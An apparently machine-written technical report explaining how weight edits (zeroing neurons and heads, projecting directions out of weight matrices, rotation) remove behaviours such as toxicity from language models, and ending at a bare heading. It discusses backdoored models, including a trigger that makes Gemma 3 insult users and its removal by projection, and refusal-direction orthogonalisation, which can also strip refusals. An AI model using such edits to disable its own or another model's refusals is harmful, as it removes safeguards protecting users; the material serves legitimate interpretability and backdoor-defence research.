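# Removing learned behaviour from language models by projecting out subspaces, rotating output directions or ablating neurons

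## What a component writes, and three ways to change it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training can produce unwanted behaviour. The model may write toxic text, or make mistakes in a maths problem because of an irrelevant detail. It may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. It may also learn a misaligned disposition, a broad tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users.

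Developers usually respond with more training, but they can also edit the weights directly so that the parts of the network responsible for the behaviour produce something different. Ablation replaces a part's entire output with zero or another fixed value. Projection subtracts only the share of the output along one chosen direction, and rotation changes the output's direction but not its length. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes weight edits, which change the computation for every later input, from activation patching, a common research technique that alters the network's internal values during a single run.

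### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose attention heads carry information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose neurons work on each token separately. Both parts compute something from the current stream and add the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers say that a component, meaning one neuron or one head, "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it.

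The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream linearly into a score for every possible next token. Each score is therefore also a sum with one term per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. So it makes sense to ask how much a single neuron contributes to an answer, and a contribution can be removed by subtracting it.

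Normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) describes the "pre-norm" layout, in which normalisation comes before the attention and MLP parts, so it rescales what they read but their outputs enter the stream directly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most of the normalisation step can be merged into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor. This factor depends on the whole stream, so deleting one component's output slightly changes how strongly later layers read everything else. The arithmetic below ignores this effect.

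### What one neuron or head adds

A neuron has input weights and an output vector. The input weights determine its activation, a single number a that varies from token to token. The output vector w stays fixed. What the neuron adds to the stream is the product of the two:

c = a · w

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the gated MLPs of recent models, where each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector. In either design, the input affects only how much the neuron writes and with which sign. The neuron always writes along the same line, which is set by one column of the MLP's output matrix.

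A head is less restricted. It first forms an internal result r, a weighted mix of information from the tokens it attends to, and then multiplies r by its own output matrix:

c = W_O · r

Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs. A head's internal result r often has only 64 or 128 entries, so the head can write only within a subspace of at most that many dimensions, though the direction within it changes with the input. Each column of the head's output matrix W_O acts as an output vector for one entry of r, so projection can be applied to a head column by column.

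Because both kinds of component write into the same space, *Weight Patching* (2026) uses both heads and single neurons as its basic units. The shared space also means that both can be measured on the same scale. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score a component by the dot product of its contribution c with a unit vector d, written dᵀc. The score is positive if the component pushes the stream along d and negative if it pushes the opposite way.

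### Behaviours as directions

Anyone who uses projection or rotation to change a behaviour such as toxicity assumes that it corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and that the model shows more of the behaviour the further the stream extends in that direction. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of it. In the strong version, networks represent all their features (the properties or concepts they pick up from their input) as directions. In the weak version, they represent some of them this way.

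The evidence they collect counts against the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several place the numbers used in addition on a spiral. The weak version has considerable support, including for detoxification, truthfulness and sycophancy. But Lee and colleagues stress that a result for one feature in one model may not hold for other features or models. Much of the literature also assumes linearity to justify its tools, without testing that assumption.

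Whether researchers find a direction for a feature also depends on how they define the feature. In one experiment in the survey, researchers studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property along a direction, told black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers redefined the two classes as the player's own discs and the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. A failed search for a "toxicity direction" may therefore mean that toxicity has no direction in that model, or only that the researcher defined the category wrongly.

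### Why one neuron serves several uses

Most neurons in language models have more than one purpose, so ablation is not the obvious edit and directions matter. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation for these neurons. Its experiments train small networks on synthetic data and find that they can store more features than they have dimensions, for example five features in two dimensions. The features then get directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. This causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network can tolerate this when each feature is rarely active, because most of the possible collisions then never happen.

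If a model has more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues this using the pigeonhole principle. As a result, neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For example, one neuron might fire for city names, date formats and programming tokens.

Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and many neurons will write partly along almost any given direction.

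It is less clear how much this undermines neuron-level editing. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemanticity as widespread and find further hidden meanings in neurons by splitting up their activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. These findings are compatible, because a small group of neurons can control behaviour on one task while each neuron also has other functions, which ablation would damage.

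### One neuron, three edits

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, a neuron has output vector w = (3, 4, 0), and an unwanted behaviour, say toxicity, lies along d = (1, 0, 0). If the neuron's activation on some token is 2, it adds (6, 8, 0) to the stream, which has a component of 6 along d. We place d on an axis only for convenience. The stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same.

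| Edit | New output vector | Part along d | Length | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Zeroing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Projection | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Rotation into the plane orthogonal to d | (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 5 | about 3.16 |

All three edits stop this neuron from writing along d, whatever its activation. They differ in their effect on the 4 units along the second axis, which may serve a different purpose. Zeroing removes them, and projection leaves them unchanged. Rotation raises them to 5, so the neuron's output keeps its original length but becomes a quarter larger along the second axis.

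Squared length gives a simple measure of how much each edit takes away, because by Pythagoras' theorem it divides exactly between perpendicular parts. The squared length of w is 9 + 16 = 25. Zeroing removes all of it. Projection removes (w·d)², which is 9. For a unit vector d, the dot product w·d equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle θ between them, so the fraction that projection removes is

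(w·d)² / |w|² = cos²θ

Here cos θ is 3/5 and the fraction is 36%. In a real model the fraction is usually far smaller. For an output vector pointing in a random direction in a stream of n dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/n, or about 0.02% when n is 4,096. Neurons that help to produce a behaviour should align with its direction much better than chance. For other neurons, projection barely changes the output, while zeroing still removes all of it.

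Squared length measures how much the vector changes, but the change in behaviour can be far out of proportion to that. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had an AI agent edit the weights of a small model to improve its mathematics. In one search the agent changed 1,023 values in a single column of an MLP's output matrix, and accuracy on unseen problems rose by 29.45 percentage points. A second search changed 1,037,572 values in the same matrix for a gain of 5 points. These edits were meant to add ability, but the size of an edit can also be a poor guide to its effect when the aim is to remove a behaviour.

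### Rows, columns and cells

With more than one component, it helps to use a table in which each row is a component, each column is a direction, and each cell shows how far the component's output vector extends along that direction. The neuron from the example is now neuron A, and there are two other neurons.

| | Along d (toxicity) | Along a second direction | Along a third direction | Share of squared length along d |
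|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 36% |
| Neuron B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Neuron C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11% |

Ablating neuron A deletes its row, including the 4, but B and C still write along d. Projecting d out of every component that writes to the stream deletes only the first column. Projecting d out of A and B alone deletes two cells and leaves the 1 that C contributes. Fu and colleagues use this selective approach, projecting d out of the neurons and heads with the highest average score dᵀc.

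Cells can also be negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information out of the stream by writing the negative of what they read. Deleting the whole column would remove these negative cells along with the rest, but ablating a component that writes against d would strengthen the unwanted behaviour. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting only from components whose average score is positive.

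Whether to delete a row or a column depends on which is purer. A row is pure when its component does little besides the unwanted behaviour, and cos²θ is a rough gauge of that. For neuron B, zeroing and projection have the same effect. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) supplies evidence from words with two meanings. It compares neurons in the language model GPT-2 that are selective for one sense with neurons that do not distinguish the two. Ablating the selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating the others. It made the model worse at predicting sentences with the targeted sense and had little effect on sentences with the other sense. The absolute effects were small, as expected when switching off a few dozen neurons among thousands.

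A column is pure when its direction carries only the unwanted behaviour. The columns above are at right angles to one another, which makes projection look more precise than it usually is. Directions in real models are rarely perfectly orthogonal, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), and they can change from layer to layer. Suppose that some useful behaviour lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Neuron A writes 5 units along it before the projection and only 3.2 afterwards, an unintended loss. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) documents a case in which a backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so projecting it out weakened those refusals. If a few dedicated neurons had produced the backdoor, ablating them would have left other components able to write along the shared direction.

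Editing single cells limits the damage to other directions and other components, but it depends on choosing the right direction and components, and a mistake in either choice can leave some of the behaviour in place. The edit can also be made within one neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weight vector w into several directions, each tied to a set of related words, and remove one of them, v, by replacing w with w − (w·v)v. This suppressed the neuron's function tied to v and preserved its other functions. They use rotations only to search for v, so their method is not a rotation edit in the sense of the example.

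### "Subspace surgery"

A behaviour may need several directions, which together span a subspace. "Subspace surgery" is the informal name for weight edits that remove or alter such a subspace, and it covers quite different algorithms. *Model Surgery* (2024) trains a probe for a behaviour and then edits selected rows of the MLP's gate matrix, which changes when neurons fire but not their output vectors. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) applies what it calls projection surgery to the next layer's weights, so that layer no longer responds to the subspace, although the earlier layer can still write to it.

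*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a training-free "Closed-Form Surgery", uses the subspace to represent harmless material that the edit must avoid. With 500 sample queries, this protected subspace took up 26.6% of the dimensions on average. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) uses the usual projection but applies it only to a LoRA adapter, a small trained update stored separately from the main weights, so what the original model writes in that subspace remains.

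## Zeroing neurons and attention heads

Ablation is the bluntest of the three edits. The researcher scores neurons or attention heads by how much they seem to contribute to the behaviour, decides how many to remove, chooses a value to replace their activity, and tests the edited model on both the target behaviour and unrelated material.

### Scoring the components

The scores that need the least compute compare a neuron's activity on two kinds of text. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), a study of toxicity, ran language models on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and recorded each neuron's highest value on each comment. It then computed each neuron's AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the neuron's values separate the two groups perfectly.

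A neuron can respond to toxic text without doing much to produce it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how selectively units in image classifiers responded to one class of image and how much removing those units hurt performance. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network that recognised handwritten digits and −0.428 in a larger one trained on photographs. Selectivity was a better predictor of a neuron's effect on toxicity. When Suau and colleagues weakened randomly chosen neurons instead of the high-AUROC ones, the model got worse at ordinary text and stayed almost as toxic as before.

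Attribution scores estimate a component's effect on the output. The direct way to measure this effect is to change one activation and rerun the model, but the models in Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching approximates all the effects together. It uses an input x that produces the behaviour and a slightly altered input x′ that does not:

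score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation and L is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how L responds to a small change in a. The estimate fails when the gradient is near zero at x but a larger change in a would affect L. Integrated gradients (IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, under modified rules.

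A learned mask is a way to choose a whole set of neurons or attention heads to remove. Each one gets a weight between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and training adjusts these weights to weaken the behaviour while preserving ordinary performance.

### Which scores find components that matter

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested several scores by using them to choose which rows of weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. Zeroing a row in either input matrix of a gated MLP holds one neuron at zero. In other matrices, it removes something else, such as one entry of an attention head's internal result.

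The first test removed the 30% of rows that each score ranked as least important, which should be nearly harmless if the score is good. The test measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column shows how closely the ranking from 8 text samples matched the ranking from 128, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Score | Stability of the ranking | Perplexity after removal |
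|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size times activation size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and IG rankings combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two rankings that were most stable across samples were by far the worst, even though researchers often trust a score for that stability. Mean activation was somewhat informative, since removing its top 30% of rows did even more damage than removing its bottom 30%, but it placed many essential rows near the bottom.

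Removing 30% of a model's rows is pruning, on a much larger scale than a targeted edit. In a second test, closer to the subject of this report, Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows to add a behaviour, making models refuse harmful requests more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 2% of rows by an LRP-based score raised refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 81%. Zeroing the same number of random rows from each of the same layers gave 27% on average, so the individual rows mattered as well as the layers. Zeroing rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusals.

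LRP and IG both worked, yet their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6%. Li and Subramani also found that two attribution methods largely disagreed about which components mattered for the same task. A good score therefore identifies one set of components with the desired effect, but there may be many such sets. This makes a behaviour harder to remove, because components outside the chosen set may also be able to produce it.

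### How many to remove, and what to put in their place

The number of components zeroed has to be large enough to remove the behaviour without breaking the model. Suau and colleagues reduced toxicity in MPT-7B only slightly, even when they zeroed the best number of high-AUROC neurons. Zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised both perplexity and toxicity, and zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000. The best number also differed between models, so it has to be searched for each time.

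The replacement value matters because later layers were trained on the component's usual output. Take a neuron with output vector w whose activation a has mean ā, and fix the activation at v. The average squared change in what the neuron writes is

|w|² · (Var(a) + (ā − v)²)

The variance term is the information lost when the activation stops depending on the input, and it is the same for every fixed v. The other term comes entirely from the choice of v. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. It carries very little information to later layers, but setting it to zero subtracts roughly 10w from the stream at every token. Those layers then receive a stream unlike any in training, which alone can make the model fail.

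The mean is the best constant by this formula, but the neuron may never take that value. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. Zeroing it changes its value on only 10% of tokens, while setting it to 1 changes its value on all of them. Yet the average squared change is 10 for zero and 9 for the mean, so squared distance is not enough to tell which is safer.

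Another option is resampling, which copies the component's activation from a different input. The copied value is normal for that component but carries information about the wrong text. If the two inputs are independent draws from the same data, the average squared change is |w|² · 2Var(a), twice the minimum. Li and Subramani also describe optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss.

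*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared different values for replacing random entries of the heads' internal results. Most but not all of these entries cluster around zero. The original Mistral 7B predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. With half of the entries replaced, it predicted 51% when they were set to their most common value, 50% when set to their mean and 48% when set to zero. Resampling them from random or generated text lowered accuracy to 18–27%.

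### Zero or mean

Studies that directly compare zero and mean ablation have reached different conclusions. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that zeroing did significantly less damage than mean ablation in convolutional image classifiers. Like the neuron above with a mean of 1, the units in those networks output exactly zero when inactive, which may be why zeroing them did less damage.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, also chose zero ablation, but for a different reason. They trained 54 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They found that the effects of mean ablation varied much more between models than those of zero ablation, which made the results harder to interpret.

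Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with both values and got largely the same results. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two values correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. (A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task.) For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method.

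These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2018 study measured total damage in image networks, while the reward-model study examined consistency between models. Two methods can also rank edits alike, and so correlate, even if one does more harm overall. For language models, the evidence suggests that replacing activations with zero or with their mean usually leads to similar conclusions, though agreement is weaker for single neurons. A researcher ablating a few neurons has good reason to try both.

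### Circuit Breaking

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) was an early attempt to remove a behaviour in this way. It targeted toxicity in GPT-2 Small by cutting connections between components instead of removing the components. It represented the model as a graph of 158 nodes (the input, the output, every attention head and every MLP block) joined by 11,611 edges. Cutting the edge from one head to another stops the second head from receiving the first head's output but leaves that output available to the rest of the model, so the method suits components with several uses.

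They learned a mask over the edges that minimised

loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · R

where R grows with the number of edges cut. The first term protects general ability and the second rewards the model for predicting toxic text badly. The third keeps the edit small, and its weight λ increased during training, so the search first found cuts that worked and then dropped the unnecessary ones. For ordinary text they used 10,000 samples from web pages, and for toxic text, posts from a 4chan forum.

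The final mask cut 12 edges when the replacement value was zero, and 84 when it was the mean and α was slightly smaller. The researchers prompted each model with toxic text and had a classifier score the continuations from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average toxicity | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
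| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on the first two terms | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting edges had little effect on other behaviour, but it reduced toxicity less than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning removed almost all of the toxicity, but the model could no longer continue ordinary text properly when something toxic came before it. The mask was meant to raise the loss on toxic text, but that loss rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 edges cut and fell slightly with 84. The edited models wrote less toxic text, although they could still predict it about as well as before.

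### Dampening neurons

Suau and colleagues suspected that zeroing was failing on MPT-7B because it blocked everything the neurons carried. Their alternative, AurA, weakens each neuron in proportion to how well it detects toxicity. It applies to neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 and multiplies their values by

1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.5 (chance) keeps its full output, one with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector is set to zero. Because weak detectors barely change, the researcher no longer has to choose how many neurons to edit. The factors can be multiplied into the weights once, so the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs.

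The table compares AurA with zeroing the best number of neurons Suau and colleagues found for each model. Toxicity is the score given to the model's continuations of a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Toxicity, zeroing | Perplexity change, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity change, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.1 times lower | −0.01 | 2.1 times lower | +0.52 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1 times lower | +0.06 | 1.8 times lower | +0.34 |
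| Llama 2 7B | 2.9 times lower | +1.94 | 1.7 times lower | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 times lower | +0.54 | 2.2 times lower | +0.72 |

AurA was clearly better on the first two models, but zeroing removed more toxicity from Llama 2 and Mistral. On Llama 2, zeroing also lowered the score on common-sense questions by about 4 percentage points, while AurA left it almost unchanged. On Mistral, zeroing had no comparable drawback. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral uses a gated MLP design. Recent models generally do too, so the case for dampening over zeroing is weaker for them than for the first two models.

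AurA also depends on its examples. It could not counteract some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, probably because the toxic comments used for scoring did not cover those traits.

### Neurons with other uses

Ablating a component is likely to damage more than the target behaviour because of superposition. Tanwar and Atanasova found this in reward models trained to prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless. They compared the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in a model trained only for helpfulness with the top 10% in one trained only for harmlessness. The shared neurons made up about 50% of the two sets combined, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the same layers.

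They then ablated neurons in a model trained to be both helpful and harmless. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and by 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found only in the harmlessness set lowered it by about 1 point on each. Removing the most influential neurons therefore affected both aims.

Li and Subramani measured the problem across six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons. Each circuit contained the parts that ranked in the top 10% by attribution on at least half of 1,000 examples.

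They tested necessity and specificity. Necessity is how much more accuracy a task loses when its circuit is zeroed than when a random set of the same size and type is zeroed, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is zeroed. Each cell below gives one figure for each of the two attribution methods.

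| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |

Necessity averaged about 51% for neurons. For heads and MLP blocks, it averaged 56% under one attribution method and 11% under the other. A circuit of heads and blocks could therefore look important compared with random parts, even though zeroing it damaged a task about as much as zeroing a different task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks.

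Single neurons were far more specific. But as the last row of the table shows, few of the neurons that mattered for one example mattered for most others. Zeroing the common ones can still greatly reduce performance on a task, as the necessity figure shows. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, however, the low overlap means that some prompts may depend on neurons outside the edited set. In one task, completing a sentence with the right person's name, zeroing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

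### Later layers compensate

Ablation can also fail because the rest of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads was removed, a later layer appeared to take over its function. This happens without retraining, because the later heads receive a residual stream that lacks the earlier output and so produce a different output themselves. Normalisation can add to the effect by scaling up what remains of the stream when ablation reduces its magnitude.

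We can measure compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. Suppose a head adds 2 units directly to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, ablating it would lower that score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.5, later parts of the model have restored the other 1.5, which is the amount of self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this measure to individual heads, replacing their activations with resampled ones. One experiment used a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, a small open model. Across several models, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so ablating a head usually still had some effect.

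Self-repair distorts the scores as well as the edit. A score based on what a component writes directly, such as the dot product dᵀc from the previous section, will overstate the effect of removing it. Ablating components one at a time can understate their importance, because a head with a good backup looks unimportant even if the two together produce the behaviour. A learned mask partly avoids both errors because it is trained on the final output, after any compensation, with many components removed together.

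Pochinkov and colleagues note that redundancy is common even in transformers trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so favours networks with such backups.

### Where ablation works well

Ablation has practical advantages over edits that target a direction. It does not require the behaviour to correspond to a direction, so it avoids the errors of estimating one. It is also easy to inspect. The 12 edges removed in *Circuit Breaking* fit in a single diagram, and anyone can restore them one by one to see what each contributed. When the edit zeroes weights, as in Eswar and colleagues' work, the result is an ordinary model file that needs no special software.

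Zeroing works best on components with a single use, and some such components exist. When Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, the parts found in only one circuit were rarely specific to that circuit's task, except for addition. Zeroing the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks.

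## Projecting a direction or subspace out of the weights

Projection removes the part of a component's output that lies along a chosen direction and keeps the rest. Suppose a researcher has a unit vector d for the unwanted behaviour, for example from the difference between the model's average activations with and without that behaviour. The researcher can then build the projection into the weights so that the model no longer writes along d.

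### The edit to one matrix

A component's output matrix W turns its internal activations z into the vector Wz, which it adds to the residual stream. Each column w of W is an output vector, and its part along d is d(dᵀw). Subtracting that part from every column gives

W′ = W − ddᵀW = (I − ddᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by dᵀ shows that the edit works: dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0, because dᵀd = 1 for a unit vector. The component therefore writes nothing along d, whatever its activations. The matrix that the edit subtracts, ddᵀW, has rank one, so anyone who stores d and the row of numbers dᵀW can undo the edit.

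Projecting a direction or subspace out of a model's weights is called weight orthogonalisation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) popularised it as a permanent equivalent of projecting the direction out of the model's activations while it runs.

A behaviour may need k directions instead of one. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, the edit becomes

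W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

Removing a subspace one direction at a time requires the directions to be perpendicular. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) span the first two axes, so removing that subspace from the output vector (3, 4, 2) should leave (0, 0, 2). Removing the first direction and then the second instead leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 2), which again has a component along the first direction. Researchers therefore start by finding perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace.

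### Why it equals projection at run time

The run-time version replaces the stream h with Ph, where P = I − ddᵀ, once after the embedding and again after every addition to the stream, and leaves the weights unchanged. The rank-k version takes little compute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies it to a stream of 5,120 dimensions as h − U(Uᵀh), which avoids building a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix.

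The weight version applies P to the embeddings, output matrices and output biases. Both versions give the same model because P is linear, so P(a + b) = Pa + Pb, and because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

1. At the start, the run-time version turns a token's embedding e into Pe. The edited weights already contain Pe, so the two streams match and have no part along d.
2. Suppose that the streams match for every token when a component reads them. The component's reading weights are the same in both versions, so it produces the same activations z.
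3. The component writes Wz + b, where b is its output bias. The run-time version then has P(h + Wz + b) = h + PWz + Pb, since Ph = h. The edited weights give h + (PW)z + Pb, which is the same vector.
4. The new stream has no part along d either, so the argument repeats for each later component. The final scores must therefore match too.

The two versions match each other, but both differ from the original model by more than the missing direction. Later components receive a changed residual stream, and their outputs may change as a result, for example through self-repair.

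The equivalence lets a researcher test the removal of a direction at run time and make the removal permanent only if it works. But it holds only if the run-time projection follows every addition. The study of persona subspaces applied the projection at only three layers, so later layers can write along the removed directions again.

### Which matrices need the edit

Any unedited component that writes to the residual stream can reintroduce d. An unedited output bias adds the same amount along d at every token. Some older models also add a position embedding at each token, which also needs the edit. A LoRA adapter that adds BA to W needs P applied to B, because P(W + BA) = PW + (PB)A.

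Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer outputs a weighted sum of the experts' outputs (*TENP*, 2026). Projecting d out of this sum is the same as projecting it out of each term, so every expert needs the edit. An unedited expert can still write along d whenever the router selects it, and the behaviour may return on only some inputs.

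Editing only a limited range of layers also breaks the equivalence, because whatever the embedding and earlier layers wrote along d stays in the residual stream, but it can still be the better choice. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* compares several ranges in a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user. The method estimates a separate direction for each layer and protects the model's refusals. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the insult, and KL divergence measures how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts.

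| Layers edited | Attack success rate | Loss of capability | Rise in harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3% | 0.21% | 5.83 points | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 0% | 3.45% | 2.48 points | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 0% | 4.05% | 2.08 points | 0.22 |

Including the early layers removed the last few successful attacks and harmed refusals less, but it reduced general ability far more. These results come from one attack on one model, so the best range of layers may differ for other attacks or models.

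### Output side, input side or both

Replacing W with (I − ddᵀ)W removes d from the matrix's output, while W(I − ddᵀ) removes it from the input. The input-side form suits matrices that read from the residual stream, such as an MLP's input weights. It prevents d from affecting the component through that matrix but leaves d in the stream for other components.

Applying the input-side edit to every matrix that reads from the stream, including the one that computes the final scores, is almost the same as editing every matrix that writes to it, because ignoring d has the same effect as reading a stream without it. The only difference is that, with the input-side edit, the part of the stream along d still contributes to the size used in normalisation.

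The choice matters more when the researcher edits only some components. An output-side edit reduces the amount of d that every later component can read, whereas an input-side edit cuts off particular uses of it. For an attention head, whose value matrix W_V reads from the stream and whose output matrix W_O writes to it, a researcher can do both:

(I − ddᵀ)W_O W_V(I − ddᵀ)

The head then neither copies d from other tokens nor writes along it. However, d can still affect which tokens the head attends to, because separate query and key matrices determine that.

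An output matrix W takes the component's internal activations a as input, not the residual stream, so an input-side edit to it has a different effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that projecting a unit vector u out of the input side of W removes exactly (Wu)(uᵀa) from the output, which is a fixed vector times a number that depends on the input. If u selects a single neuron, this is zero ablation of that neuron.

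### Normalisation between the component and the stream

Most open models use the pre-norm layout, so normalisation does not alter what a component writes. However, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) notes that Gemma 2 normalises before and after each component, and OLMo 2 only after. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that also normalises before and after.

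The usual normalization method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Unequal gains can undo the projection. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and a component's output after projection is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to d. Gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (4, −6), whose dot product with d is −2.4.

If the gains were equal, the output would stay perpendicular to d after normalisation. But projection shortens the output, and normalisation scales what is left back up. The edit then starts to resemble a rotation, because the components in the remaining directions are larger than they were before it.

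Ignoring the normalisation step can also distort measurements of what each component writes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) adds up the contributions of attention heads in OLMo 3 and compares the total with the real output. The ratio was 3.05 without the normalisation step and 0.9999 with it. The step uses a scaling factor that changes from token to token, so it cannot be built into the weights.

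*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes the original transformer design as normalising the whole stream after each addition. In such a model, normalisation can give the stream a part along d again after it has been removed, even if no component writes along d.

### Reading along one direction and subtracting another

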